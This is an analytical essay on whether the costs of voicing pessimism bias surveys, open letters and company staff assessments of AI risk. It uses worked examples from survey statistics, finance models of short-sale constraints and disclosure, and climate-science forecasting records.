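# Does the cost of voicing pessimism bias expert judgments of AI risk?

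## How expert opinion on AI risk is gathered, and where silence enters

Governments and companies that want to know how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) could become have no long record of AI disasters to count, so they rely on expert judgment, meaning what people who build or study AI systems expect to happen. Experts disagree, so somebody usually combines their answers into one figure or text, such as the median of a survey or the wording of an open letter. The result, called an aggregated judgment, can reflect only what the experts were willing to say.

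An engineer who thinks her AI company's next model is dangerous might be asked for her view through an academic's questionnaire, a forecasting institute's paid panel, an open letter passed round by a colleague, or an internal form her manager wants completed before the release. She risks little by answering that the model is fine. If she answers that it is dangerous, she may annoy her manager, or worse, so she may soften her answer or not reply. A cost asymmetry is a difference between what a person risks by voicing a pessimistic view and what they risk by voicing an optimistic one. (Here, a pessimist is someone who thinks serious harm from AI is likely, and an optimist is someone who thinks it unlikely; either may expect AI to progress fast or slowly.) If enough engineers are in her position, the published figure will understate how worried they are. The size of that effect is a separate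 question from whether she is right about the model.

### Four ways of merging opinions

The academic's questionnaire is an example of the broadest method, the survey of researchers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the largest such survey of its time in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before, about 20,000 people. They offered $50, kept the invitation vague and promised to anonymise the results. They received replies from 2,778 people, 15% of the working addresses. The acknowledgements list many respondents who agreed to be named, but the paper does not link names to answers. It reports both the mean and the median probability that respondents gave to very bad outcomes. A few very high answers raise the mean, but making those answers more extreme does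 not change the median, which is the middle answer.

A forecasting panel questions fewer people, but repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Its first three rounds drew 339 experts from computer science, economics, AI companies and policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts, and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of monthly surveys and can win prizes for accuracy. The institute has to know who gave which answer because it scores the same people over time. Readers mostly see each group's median, as in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers a round of questions on AI catastrophe.

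Public statements depend on their wording and involve no calculation. In July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government to support tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A copy of the signatory list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier* has 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. Signers accept the whole text, so it can go only as far as the most cautious person the organisers hope to keep will accept. Employers can also influence the wording. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI had helped shape the language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A list of signers also doesn't show how many employees read the text, agreed with it and did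 not sign.

Finally, companies assess their own models. A system card, the technical document that accompanies a model's release, consists largely of tests; Anthropic's February 2026 card includes checks on the model's safeguards and evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Companies turn to staff opinion when the tests are no longer informative. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes such a case in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The review examines Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had reached the highest level that most of the relevant tests could measure, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Anthropic could tell who had given which answers, because it wrote to some of the respondents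 afterwards. Outsiders saw a summary of the survey and the conclusion that the risk was very low.

### Where a view can drop out

People decide whether to enter or leave a field long before anyone surveys them. Someone who thinks AI is likely to end badly may never take a job building it, or may take one and leave. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported one such departure. Resigning gave the researcher a public voice, but the next staff survey at Anthropic will include one fewer pessimist. Worry about AI is also a reason to go into AI safety research, and Nolan noted that key staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. Survey organisers then narrow the pool further by choosing whom to contact. Grace and colleagues wrote to published authors, so a company engineer who publishes nothing could not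 have taken part.

Next, people decide whether to answer. If those who don't answer hold different opinions from those who do, the result has non-response bias. A self-selected audience is an extreme case. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard event, using a question about human extinction almost identical to one in the 2023 researcher survey, and the two groups answered very differently. Self-selection is probably part of the reason, but the populations, answer formats and dates also differed.

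The same thing happened to the forecasting panel, even though its sample was carefully built. Staff of leading AI labs made up 18% of the panel's target group but only 8% of those who responded. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a philanthropic movement in which concern about AI catastrophe is common, made up 14% of the target group but 28% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues correct for this by weighting the answers, counting each lab employee's for more and each Effective Altruist's for less until the proportions roughly match the target. This corrects the mix of groups, but not any difference within a group between people who responded and people who didn't. If the worried lab employees were the ones who declined, giving more weight to their unworried colleagues makes the error bigger. The gap alone doesn't show that this happened, because lab staff are busy and that could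 also explain their low response.

Hiding the topic is a better but limited defence. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics from the group behind the researcher survey, points out that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so people could hardly have stayed away because of questions they had not seen. It adds that about 95% of people who answered one question carried on to the end. The group concedes that safety researchers are probably more likely to take part and that a few researchers decline because of their opinions, but it judges both groups too small to matter much. Although the organisers are defending their own work, the completion rate makes it unlikely that many people quit on reaching the questions about extinction, but it doesn't show whether those who stayed answered frankly.

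An expert who does answer may still not say what she thinks. Murphy and colleagues list as a standing problem of AI forecasting that participants may use a survey to express preferences instead of beliefs. In the Anthropic staff survey, five of the 16 participants first gave answers that implied a higher risk, and the company followed up with them by direct message. METR thought that a conversation could press people towards reassuring answers more than a form does. It had no reason to think that the pressure was strong in this case, though it had read only summaries of the exchanges. The form also limited what staff could report. On the most important question, whether the model could soon stand in for an entry-level researcher, the lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% and one who put it at 1% would both honestly have ticked the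 same box.

Even when experts answer frankly, a report can misstate their answers. In its original review, METR (2026) objected to Anthropic's statement that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, because one participant had never directly answered. METR expected Anthropic to correct this. METR's review itself went through Anthropic, which had the right to veto publication but made no redactions. Reporting errors can also occur without fear or self-interest. The Forecasting Research Institute revised the report on its first panel results, although no one had held anything back. Readers had shown that the published wording did not match the question, which asked panellists to predict what the panel itself would later say.

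### Selection and shading

Some of these losses come from a coarse answer format or reporting mistakes. The rest come from selection or shading. Selection distorts the results when people with some views are more likely than others to be in the sample or to answer. Shading is giving a milder or stronger answer than one believes. The engineer who deletes the email contributes to selection. If she replies with 5% when she believes 20%, she is shading.

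It is tempting to think that enough respondents will wash either of them out. An invented example shows why they will not. Say that half of a field are pessimists, and that 10% of the pessimists answer a survey against 20% of the optimists. (The share of people holding a view who voice it is the speaking rate for that view.) Invite 1,000 people and 50 pessimists and 100 optimists reply, so the survey puts pessimists at a third of the field. Invite 100,000 and the replies are 5,000 and 10,000, which is a third again. In general, if *p* is the true share of pessimists and *a* and *b* are the speaking rates of pessimists and optimists, the share that turns up in the sample is

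*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

and the number of people invited appears nowhere in it. What does shrink is the margin of error, from about eight percentage points either way to less than one. The bigger survey is wrong with more confidence. Shading survives in the same way: if every pessimist halves her estimate, ten thousand halved estimates average out to a halved estimate.

The choice between mean and median matters more than the sample size. Suppose five experts' real estimates of the chance of some disaster are 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 40%. The median is 5% and the mean is 13.6%. If the two most worried experts report half their real estimates, the mean falls to 7.6% but the median stays at 5%. If those two don't respond, the median drops to 2% and the mean to under 3%. So the median protects well against understatement by people far from the middle, but much less against their absence. If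 people near the middle also understate their estimates, the median falls too.

Organisers can try to reduce selection by paying more, sending reminders and hiding the topic. They can try to reduce shading by offering anonymity or rewarding accuracy. Murphy and colleagues tie the panel's prizes to proper scoring rules, which are formulas that give a forecaster her best expected score when she states her real belief. The best known is the Brier score, which penalises her by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes 20% expects a penalty of 0.16 if she says 20% and 0.17 if she says 10%, so stating her real belief improves her expected score by only 0.01. For a question about catastrophe by 2100, organisers also cannot score the answers for decades.

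### What a cost asymmetry is not

Someone who works at an AI company may give a calm answer about risk because she would be penalized for a pessimistic one, but there are other possible explanations. One is wishful thinking, where she wants the model to be safe and so has come to believe that it is. In that case she reports her belief accurately, but the belief itself is distorted. A rough test is whether her answer would change if nobody could ever trace it to her. It would if she were hiding her pessimism to avoid a penalty, but not if she believed what she said. The distinction is probably less clear in practice, since a person who has kept a worry to herself for years may talk herself out of it.

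Or she may not know the answer. Based on its trials of how AI affects programmers' work, METR doubts that staff give well-calibrated answers on such matters, especially about models they have barely used. This ignorance can raise an estimate as easily as lower it, and anonymity doesn't reduce it. Confidentiality agreements add to the ignorance of experts outside the company, because they cover flattering facts as well as alarming ones. They can also silence insiders. In a 2024 open letter reported by The Hill, 13 current and former employees, six of whom withheld their names, complained that such agreements stopped them from voicing concerns.

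Some differences in expert opinion reflect sincere disagreement. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in their experts' forecasts to differences between experts, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. People who read the same background material and compete for the same prizes still make very different forecasts. If company staff sound calmer than outsiders, then, they may have weighed similar evidence and reached another conclusion, or they may have joined the company because they were already optimists. The second explanation is a selection effect, which can occur even if no one is afraid to speak.

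### Three views of the silence

One view is that voicing pessimism hurts experts more than voicing optimism does, so published judgments understate their concern. A second view accepts that voicing pessimism hurts experts but holds that readers know this and can allow for it. A third view is that experts benefit more from voicing pessimism, because alarm brings attention, funding and standing, so the published figures are too pessimistic.

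Much of the disagreement is over facts that someone could in principle check. What has happened to employees who voiced concern, and would they have suffered for voicing confidence? Do the consequences extend to academics, who make up much of the survey samples but do not work for the companies? Do experts give more pessimistic answers when they are anonymous, or after they have left their jobs? The second view also requires readers to have some idea of how often pessimists and optimists respond. If a survey reports that a third of respondents are pessimists, a reader who knows that pessimists answer half as often as optimists can calculate that the true share is half. Knowing only that some pessimists keep quiet is not enough to tell how far to adjust the figure.

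## The view that published judgments understate experts' concern

In 2021 Rob Bensinger asked researchers who work on the long-term risks of AI how likely AI was to ruin humanity's future. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose staff are among the most pessimistic people in the field. The anonymous answers were more pessimistic than most of the estimates that people in the same circle had published under their own names. When a reader who collected such estimates asked why in the discussion below *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Bensinger guessed that the optimists in this small community had been more willing than the pessimists to state a number publicly.

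### Why a pessimist might not publish a number

Part of Bensinger's explanation is that researchers who call a risk likely sound like cranks predicting doomsday, while those who call it unlikely but still worth worrying about sound like sober scientists. He thought this reputational pressure had helped lead many scientists and institutions to understate the danger of COVID in January and February 2020.

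An unusual view also takes work to defend. Bensinger thinks most intellectuals assume that the world will carry on much as it is and that any real dangers are familiar ones. A researcher can publish an estimate of 2% without having to defend it, but if she publishes 60%, colleagues will ask for her argument and then dispute it. She may not have time for that, even if criticism doesn't bother her.

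An expert may also worry that publishing a high estimate would cause alarm, which could push governments into badly designed rules or, perversely, encourage companies to race each other. She fears this harm for everyone, so it isn't strictly a cost asymmetry, but it gives her more reason to keep quiet the higher her estimate is. Anonymity doesn't obviously help, because a high estimate can cause alarm even without a name on it. Bensinger recognized that this worry would have lowered the answers to his own survey too, unless respondents felt that one answer among dozens could do little damage. He also wondered whether pessimists mind being accused of starting a panic more than they mind the panic itself, in which case anonymity would help.

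Who published first could also have mattered. Very few people had published estimates, so if the first happened to be an optimist, other optimists had company and a pessimist looked odder than she would have if no one else had published. This could make an existing imbalance much worse, but it can't explain the imbalance's direction, since a pessimist who happened to go first would have had the opposite effect.

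Bensinger's evidence was mostly an impression from years of talking to people at various organisations. Another participant in the discussion gave a more specific example of shading, which was unintentional. This person only noticed afterwards that they had given unusually low estimates in two conversations with people likely to find high ones off-putting.

The reader who had asked the question was not convinced. Three earlier surveys were also anonymous, but their figures were lower than Bensinger's. If anonymity revealed hidden pessimism, those figures should have been high as well. Bensinger himself had suggested a different explanation for his results, which was that respondents knew he worked at MIRI and might have leaned towards the answer they expected him to favour.

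The stigma may also have faded since 2021. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* points out that Nobel laureates, heads of AI labs and the most cited researchers in the field now say there is a real problem, so nobody needs to present it as a fringe concern. It argues that people who act as if the belief were shameful encourage others to treat it that way. If so, pessimists are partly responsible for the stigma they face. But the essay urges them to speak plainly, which suggests that many still don't.

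### What unequal speaking rates do to the total

Suppose 50 of an AI company's 100 staff are concerned about its next model. If 20% of the concerned staff speak up and 60% of the others do, an outsider hears 10 concerned voices and 30 unconcerned ones, and concludes that a quarter of the staff are concerned when half are.

The silence of 60 people does not by itself bias the estimate. In the table, the 100 staff stay the same and only how often they speak changes.

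| Concerned staff who speak | Unconcerned staff who speak | Voices heard | Apparent share concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 10 and 30 | 25% |
| 2% | 6% | 1 and 3 | 25% |
| 20% | 20% | 10 and 10 | 50% |
| 60% | 20% | 30 and 10 | 75% |

A company where almost nobody speaks gives the same misleading answer as one where 40 people do, as long as the unconcerned are three times as likely to speak. When both groups speak equally rarely, the answer is right. This is easiest to see in odds, meaning the number of concerned people for each unconcerned one. With *p*, *a* and *b* standing for the true share and the two speaking rates, as before,

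apparent odds = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *a* / *b*

and the two speaking rates matter only through their ratio. Here the true odds are 1 to 1 and the ratio is one third, so the apparent odds are 1 to 3. With the same ratio, a company where three quarters of the staff are concerned would look evenly split.

Selective hiring and reluctance to speak can both reduce the share of pessimists heard from, and their effects multiply. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* suggests that an AI company could accept a serious risk of human extinction even if virtually every employee would prefer it not to, and gives selective hiring as one possible mechanism. If pessimists were half as likely as optimists to end up working at the company, and those who did spoke at a third of the optimists' rate, the ratio of pessimists to optimists among employees who speak would be one-sixth of the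 ratio in the field. An evenly divided field would then appear to have one concerned person in seven.

Speaking rates can also change in response to what people hear. A concerned employee who notices that only a quarter of those speaking up share her view may conclude that she is in a small minority and keep quiet. If that halves the speaking rate of the concerned staff to 10%, the next outsider hears 5 concerned voices against 30, and the apparent share of concerned staff falls to 14% even though nobody at the company has changed their mind.

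The rates of 20% and 60% are invented, however. A threefold difference in willingness to speak would be enough to hide half of the concern at this company, but we would need evidence to know whether the real difference at any company is threefold, 10%, or zero.

### A market where pessimists can only stay away

A share price also combines many opinions into one number. In 1977, Edward Miller published a well-known model of what happens to that price when pessimists can't take part. Flynn (2003), in *Limited Arbitrage, Segmentation, and Investor Heterogeneity*, describes the model as an auction in which a fixed number of shares go to whoever is most optimistic about the company.

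Suppose ten investors value a share at $1, $2, and so on up to $10, so their average valuation is $5.50. There are three shares, and each investor can own only one. At a price above $8, at most two investors want to buy, and at least one share goes unsold. Below $7, at least four compete for the three shares. The price therefore ends up between $7 and $8, and at about $8 if the sellers get the most that three buyers will pay. The other seven investors think $8 is too much, but all they can do is not buy, so the price is the same whether they think the share is slightly expensive or nearly worthless.

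If the ten opinions are closer together, running from $4.60 to $6.40 in steps of $0.20, the average is still $5.50. The third most optimistic investor now values the share at $6, so the price is about $6. That is $0.50 above the average opinion, down from $2.50, because the third-highest opinion is still two and a half steps above the average but the steps are smaller. The more investors disagree, the higher the price goes, even if the average opinion stays the same.

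Short selling would counteract this. A short seller borrows a share, sells it and hopes to buy it back later for less. If the investors at $1 and $2 in the first example each borrow a share and sell it, there are five shares to find buyers for instead of three, and the price has to drop to about $6. Daniel, Klos and Rottke (2018), in *The Dynamics of Disagreement*, give an example with two equal groups, one of which values a share at $30 and the other at $20. If there are plenty of shares to borrow, the price is $25, the average of the two. As that supply shrinks toward zero, the price approaches $30.

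Miller's argument therefore depends on short selling being scarce. Flynn gives several reasons why it would be. Few investors are pessimistic enough to expect a profit from it, and an overpriced share can become more overpriced before it falls. Many funds' rules forbid short selling. Small investors in the US had to leave 150% of the value of the shares with their broker, earning no interest. Economists call obstacles like these short-sale constraints. In a chapter of Fabozzi's *Short Selling* (2004), Miller cited 1993 data showing that short sellers had sold less than 1% of the shares of the median company on the two main US exchanges. In the book's foreword, the fund manager Clifford Asness compares a market without short selling to an election in which people who dislike the incumbent can stay at home but can't vote for the challenger. Tests of Miller's model on real share prices have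 produced conflicting results, and Doukas, Kim and Pantzalis (2006), in *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns*, found no support for it.

Even if the model is right about shares, the keenest buyers help to set a price but have no special influence on the median answer to a survey. Daniel, Klos and Rottke (2023), in *Optimists, pessimists and stock prices*, recall a competition at an English livestock show more than a century ago, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The guesses varied a lot, but their mean was exactly right, at 1,197 pounds. Low guesses counted as much as high ones. Likewise, if someone surveys all ten of Miller's investors and they answer honestly, the median is $5.50 however much they disagree. The price would still be $8 if Miller's pessimists stated their opinions publicly, whereas a survey goes wrong only if pessimists don't answer or don't answer truthfully.

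Wider disagreement does increase the error once some experts stay silent. Imagine a large field whose opinions are spread evenly across the same ten values, from $1 to $10. As in the company of 100 staff, the less optimistic half answer a survey at a rate of 20% and the more optimistic half at 60%. The survey's median is $7, which is $1.50 too high. With the narrower range of opinions, the median is $5.80, which is $0.30 too high. These errors are smaller than in Miller's market, but they grow with disagreement in the same way. Experts disagree enormously about AI risk, so a given gap in speaking rates would distort their combined judgment more than in a field where most people roughly agree.

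Hiring resembles Miller's auction more than a survey does. An AI company has a limited number of jobs, and if someone turns one down because they think the work is too dangerous, another person takes it, just as an optimist buys the share that a pessimist won't. The comparison is imperfect because worry about AI also draws some people into safety jobs at these companies.

Miller also argued that good news about a company spreads more easily than bad news, an argument that doesn't depend on an auction. Managers publicise anything that might raise the share price. A broker can recommend an underpriced share to every client, but a warning about an overpriced one is useful only to the few who own it, some of whom bought it on the broker's advice. Companies almost never announce that their own product is unsafe, and Miller notes that a plaintiff's lawyer would be glad to have such a statement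 on record. An AI company's employee creates this kind of record by writing in a risk assessment that a model is dangerous, but not by writing that it is fine.

Markets have a visible price for pessimism, which surveys lack. In the example with valuations of $30 and $20, the pessimists would pay up to $10 to borrow a share. Anyone who can see that fee and the share price can work out what both groups believe. If a researcher decides not to publish her estimate, readers have no such figure from which to infer it.

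### Climate science and "least drama"

Climate scientists have been combining their opinions in official reports since around 1990, so their forecasts can now be compared with what happened. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) gathered several such comparisons for projections by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the international body that summarises climate research. In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Summer sea ice in the Arctic shrank much faster than in any of the climate model simulations behind the IPCC's 2007 report. Temperatures rose about as much as expected, towards the upper end of the 2001 range. Brysse and colleagues concluded that any bias was towards understatement, which they called "erring on the side of least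 drama", although critics had long accused climate scientists of exaggerating to win attention and funding.

They also describe what could happen to scientists who sounded the alarm too early. In February 1992 researchers at the US space agency NASA warned that a large hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. They had measured high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and even a scientist at another US agency implied that the work was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had a complete story. Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough, so scientists faced more risk of public criticism, at least, for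 overstating a danger than for understating it.

Their interviews come closest to showing that scientists held something back. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, said that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios were worse than the figures in the report. Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC reports, thought each report had played down the more extreme possibilities. He traced this partly to the fossil fuel industry's attacks on Ben Santer, the lead author of a 1995 chapter that attributed global warming to human activity.

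The forecasting record is weaker evidence than it first appears. The IPCC's first report overestimated both warming and sea-level rise, and later reports did well on temperature, so the case for a lasting bias depends heavily on sea level and ice. Some of the comparisons used largely the same data. Brysse and colleagues concede that the comparisons cover only a small part of all climate projections, and that forecasts of a system that changes unevenly may lag behind events for reasons other than forecasters' caution.

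Ignorance is another explanation, and the treatment of the polar ice sheets in the IPCC's 2007 report shows how hard it is to rule out. Satellite and field observations had shown parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing faster than models predicted, and no one could reliably forecast what would come next. The report's authors left any future acceleration of ice flow out of their projection, which was a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres. Several of the report's authors defended the decision as the best judgment possible at the time, which may be true. But the group had considered presenting its range as a probable lower bound, and instead chose an option that made the future look less alarming. Brysse and colleagues accept that no one can yet know whether the projection was too low.

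It is also unclear how much of this comes from fear. Brysse and colleagues think that outside attacks contributed, but they put more weight on scientists' own values, which favor restraint and require more evidence for surprising claims than for dull ones. They point to geologists who resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, even though no industry had a stake in that debate. A scientist who holds dramatic claims to a higher standard may sincerely believe the milder figure. If so, anonymity would not change her answer, just as it would not change a wishful thinker's. Shanklin's remark does describe a gap between what scientists believed and what they published, but it is one man's account.

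Brysse and colleagues suspect that the habit of understatement is stronger in groups that have to agree on a text than in scientists working alone. If they are right, the climate parallel fits joint statements and company risk reports on AI better than it fits surveys, where respondents don't have to agree.

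## The view that readers can allow for the silence

On the second view of expert silence on AI, the cost of voicing pessimism need not mislead anyone, because readers can discount reassuring statements. Employers already treat job references this way. Former managers rarely criticise anyone in writing, so lukewarm praise counts against a candidate. Similarly, a reader who knows that climate panels lean towards understatement can revise the panels' figures upwards.

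### Share prices that allow for missing pessimists

Diamond and Verrecchia (1987), in *Constraints on Short-Selling and Asset Price Adjustment to Private Information*, made the idea precise in answer to Miller's argument that share prices are too high when pessimists can't sell short. Like Asness, they compare such a market to a vote in which opponents can only abstain. Since everyone knows that opponents can't vote no, the organisers can require a minimum number of yes votes instead of a simple majority. They argue that traders likewise offer less for a share because they know that some people who think badly of it have no way to sell it.

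In the model, a share is equally likely to turn out to be worth $1 or nothing. Some traders already know which. The rest have no special information and trade only because they need cash or have some to invest. A dealer trades with them one at a time, and competition forces the dealer to trade at the best estimate of the share's value given everything seen so far. In one example, a trader turns up in half of all periods, half of traders know the truth, and half already own a share. The table shows how likely the dealer is to see each event in the first period and what the dealer then thinks the share is worth.

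| What the dealer sees | Short selling allowed | Short selling banned |
|---|---|---|
| Someone buys | 25% chance, 75 cents | 25% chance, 75 cents |
| Someone sells | 25% chance, 25 cents | 12.5% chance, 25 cents |
| Nobody trades | 50% chance, 50 cents | 62.5% chance, 45 cents |

Under the ban, half of the people who want to sell own no share, so they can't. When no trade occurs, the dealer can't tell whether nobody wanted to trade or a pessimist was unable to sell, and so lowers the estimate from 50 cents to 45. This cut is just large enough to keep the estimates right on average. In both columns, the three estimates weighted by their probabilities average 50 cents, the share's average value.

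The ban does make the dealer take longer to discover that a share is worthless, because a sale would have cut the estimate to 25 cents, while the quiet period that replaces it cuts the estimate only to 45. Diamond and Verrecchia prove that a ban delays both good and bad news, but delays bad news more. They cite a 1978 study of stock analysts' advice that fits this result. Sell recommendations moved prices less than buy recommendations while only private clients had them, but more once the *Wall Street Journal* printed them.

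Anyone who relies on old prices will also be too optimistic. Suppose somebody buys at 75 cents and then nobody trades for a period. The dealer's estimate falls to about 71 cents, but the last price is still 75. Similarly, a researcher may have called the risk from AI small in an interview two years ago and avoided the subject since. Journalists can go on quoting the interview, although her silence is weak evidence that she has become less sure.

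A cost can even make the remaining pessimists more informative. If short selling is merely expensive, people who only need cash give it up first, while those who know that the share is worthless carry on. A sale then lowers the dealer's estimate to 17 cents instead of 25, so the price adjusts to the bad news faster than it would if short selling were free. By the same logic, readers might give extra weight to an employee who criticises her AI company despite the consequences. Diamond and Verrecchia doubt that this effect dominates in real markets, because costs also deter people whose news is only moderately bad.

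The result depends on traders disagreeing because some know more than others. Miller's investors just hold different opinions, and an optimist who thinks the pessimists are mistaken has no reason to bid less because of them. This difference matters less to someone who only wants to know how many experts are worried about AI, because the missing pessimists belong in that count whether or not they have inside knowledge.

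### Pessimism that comes out all at once

Prices that are right on average can still be badly wrong for a particular share for a long time. Hong and Stein (2003), in *Differences of Opinion, Rational Arbitrage and Market Crashes*, describe how such an error can end. Suppose one investor values a share at $10 and keeps the price there. A second investor thinks it is worth less and stays out. Others can see that she isn't buying, but they don't know whether she would pay $9 or only $4. Then the first investor hears bad news and sells. If the second buys at $9, everyone learns that her doubts were mild. If the price falls past $9, $8 and $7 and she still hasn't bought, they learn at each step that she is more pessimistic than they had assumed, which pushes the price down further.

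Prices can therefore fall much further than the initial news would justify. The model predicts large price movements without much news, and more big falls than big rises.

Something like this could happen with opinion on AI. After a minor accident, an AI company's confident engineers might waver and ask their quieter colleagues for reassurance, but find that they can't offer any. Published concern would then jump. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the accident had changed the quiet engineers' minds or had only led people to ask them. A government that had to decide on a safety rule the month before would have used the earlier, lower figure.

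### Why silence isn't always bad news

A more ambitious argument is that people with bad news can't hide it at all. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller can print the number on the box or leave it blank, but can't lie, since the buyer will open the box later. A seller with 100 apples will print the number. Buyers then know that a blank box holds at most 99, so a seller with 99 gains by printing the number too. The same reasoning applies to each lower number, until buyers conclude that a blank box is empty. Economists call this unravelling.

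Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who chooses which facts about a product to reveal. The buyer's best policy is to assume that whatever the salesman left out is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". The salesman then does best to reveal everything.

Applied to an AI company, the argument would be that an employee who thinks the new model is fine can say so without penalty. If all such employees did, outsiders would know that everyone else was worried, so the penalty for voicing pessimism would not hide anyone's view.

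But the apple seller gets a better price by announcing a full box, while an engineer who isn't worried gains little or nothing by saying so and may not bother. Buyers can also count the apples, whereas nobody can check whether an engineer is as calm as she says. Unravelling therefore doesn't protect against shading, because a worried engineer can claim to be calm too.

It also fails if the silent person might know nothing. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom acknowledges that his result in effect requires the buyer to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and leaves open what happens otherwise. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, took up this question for company managers who keep quiet about their forecasts. In the model, as the lecture slides *Disclosure* set it out, a manager has no private information with some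 probability, and can't prove it. Managers with good enough news disclose it. Those with worse news say nothing, and investors can't tell them from managers who have no information.

Grossman's apple example shows that a little doubt about what people know can hide a lot of bad news. Suppose every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely and half of all sellers haven't counted. A buyer who sees a blank box should then expect about 41 apples, so a seller who has counted 30 will leave the box blank and be paid as if it held 41. If only one seller in ten hasn't counted, the buyer should still expect 24 apples, and if only one in a hundred hasn't, the buyer should expect nine.

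It is often unclear why an AI company employee or a survey recipient stays silent. An employee who says nothing about a model may never have used it. A researcher who ignores a questionnaire may be on holiday, or may never answer questionnaires. An extremely sceptical reader would wrongly count all of these people as pessimists.

### Working back from the voices to the staff

Even if silence is less revealing, readers can correct for it if they know how often each side speaks. In the earlier example of a company with 100 staff, an outsider hears 10 concerned voices and 30 unconcerned ones, which suggests that 25% of staff are concerned. If the outsider knows that 20% of concerned staff speak and 60% of the others do, they can divide each count by its rate to get 10 / 0.2 = 50 concerned staff and 30 / 0.6 = 50 unconcerned. This gives the correct share of concerned staff, 50%.

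The correction depends on accurate estimates of how often each group speaks. An outsider who thinks that concerned staff speak at 40% instead of 20% estimates that 25 staff are concerned and 50 are unconcerned, which makes 33% concerned. That is closer to the truth than 25%, but most of the error remains. Doubling the guessed rate for one group halves the estimated odds that a staff member belongs to it.

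Knowing the size of the company helps a little. The mistaken outsider's estimates add up to 75 people, and the company has 100. One of the rates could be wrong, but the other 25 people could equally have no opinion, as in Dye's model. A mistake in the other direction is easier to catch. If the outsider guesses that only 10% of concerned staff speak up, they would estimate 100 concerned people and 50 unconcerned, which is more than the company employs.

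The correction also magnifies chance variation. On average 10 of the 50 concerned staff speak, but in a given month it might easily be 7 or 13. Dividing by 0.2 multiplies that difference by five, so the corrected share is 41% or 57% even when the outsider has both rates exactly right.

The same rates show what to make of one employee who has said nothing. Of the 50 concerned staff, 80% are silent, and of the 50 others, 40% are. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the probability that a silent employee is concerned:

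(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 2/3

In people, that is 40 concerned employees among 60 silent ones. By contrast, only a quarter of those who speak are concerned.

Silence is this informative only because so many of the unconcerned speak. If only 2% of the concerned and 6% of the others spoke, 49 of the concerned and 47 of the others would be silent, so the probability that a silent employee is concerned would be 51%. People with no opinion weaken the inference too. If the original company had 60 more employees, all silent and with no opinion, only 40 of its 120 silent employees would be concerned. That is 33%, compared with 31% of the whole staff.

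### Whether readers of AI surveys can make the correction

The second view holds only if readers know the speaking rates, or at least the ratio between them, and use what they know. Traders in Diamond and Verrecchia's model know how many people can't sell short, and they use this knowledge because a dealer who ignores it pays too much for shares and loses money.

Readers of AI surveys know much less. Organisers publish an overall response rate, such as the 15% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but this doesn't show whether pessimists and optimists replied at different rates. Suppose a third of respondents to a survey with that rate were pessimists. Pessimists would make up 5% of the field if everyone who didn't reply was an optimist, and 90% if everyone who didn't reply was a pessimist. Neither extreme is believable, but readers can't narrow the range from the response rate alone.

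The Forecasting Research Institute makes this correction for groups such as lab staff by weighting its panel. It can do this because it can find out where people work before inviting them, whereas it can't tell who is a pessimist until they answer. Researchers can estimate how willing pessimists and optimists are to speak, for instance by comparing anonymous answers with signed ones, but a reader can't work this out from a published median.

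Two speaking rates might not be enough. To correct a median, a reader needs a rate for each level of concern, since someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% may be more willing to answer than someone who puts it at 60%. The reader also needs a separate correction for shading. Even a reader who knows that some pessimists halve their estimates can't tell whether an answer of 10% is a sincere 10% or half of 20%.

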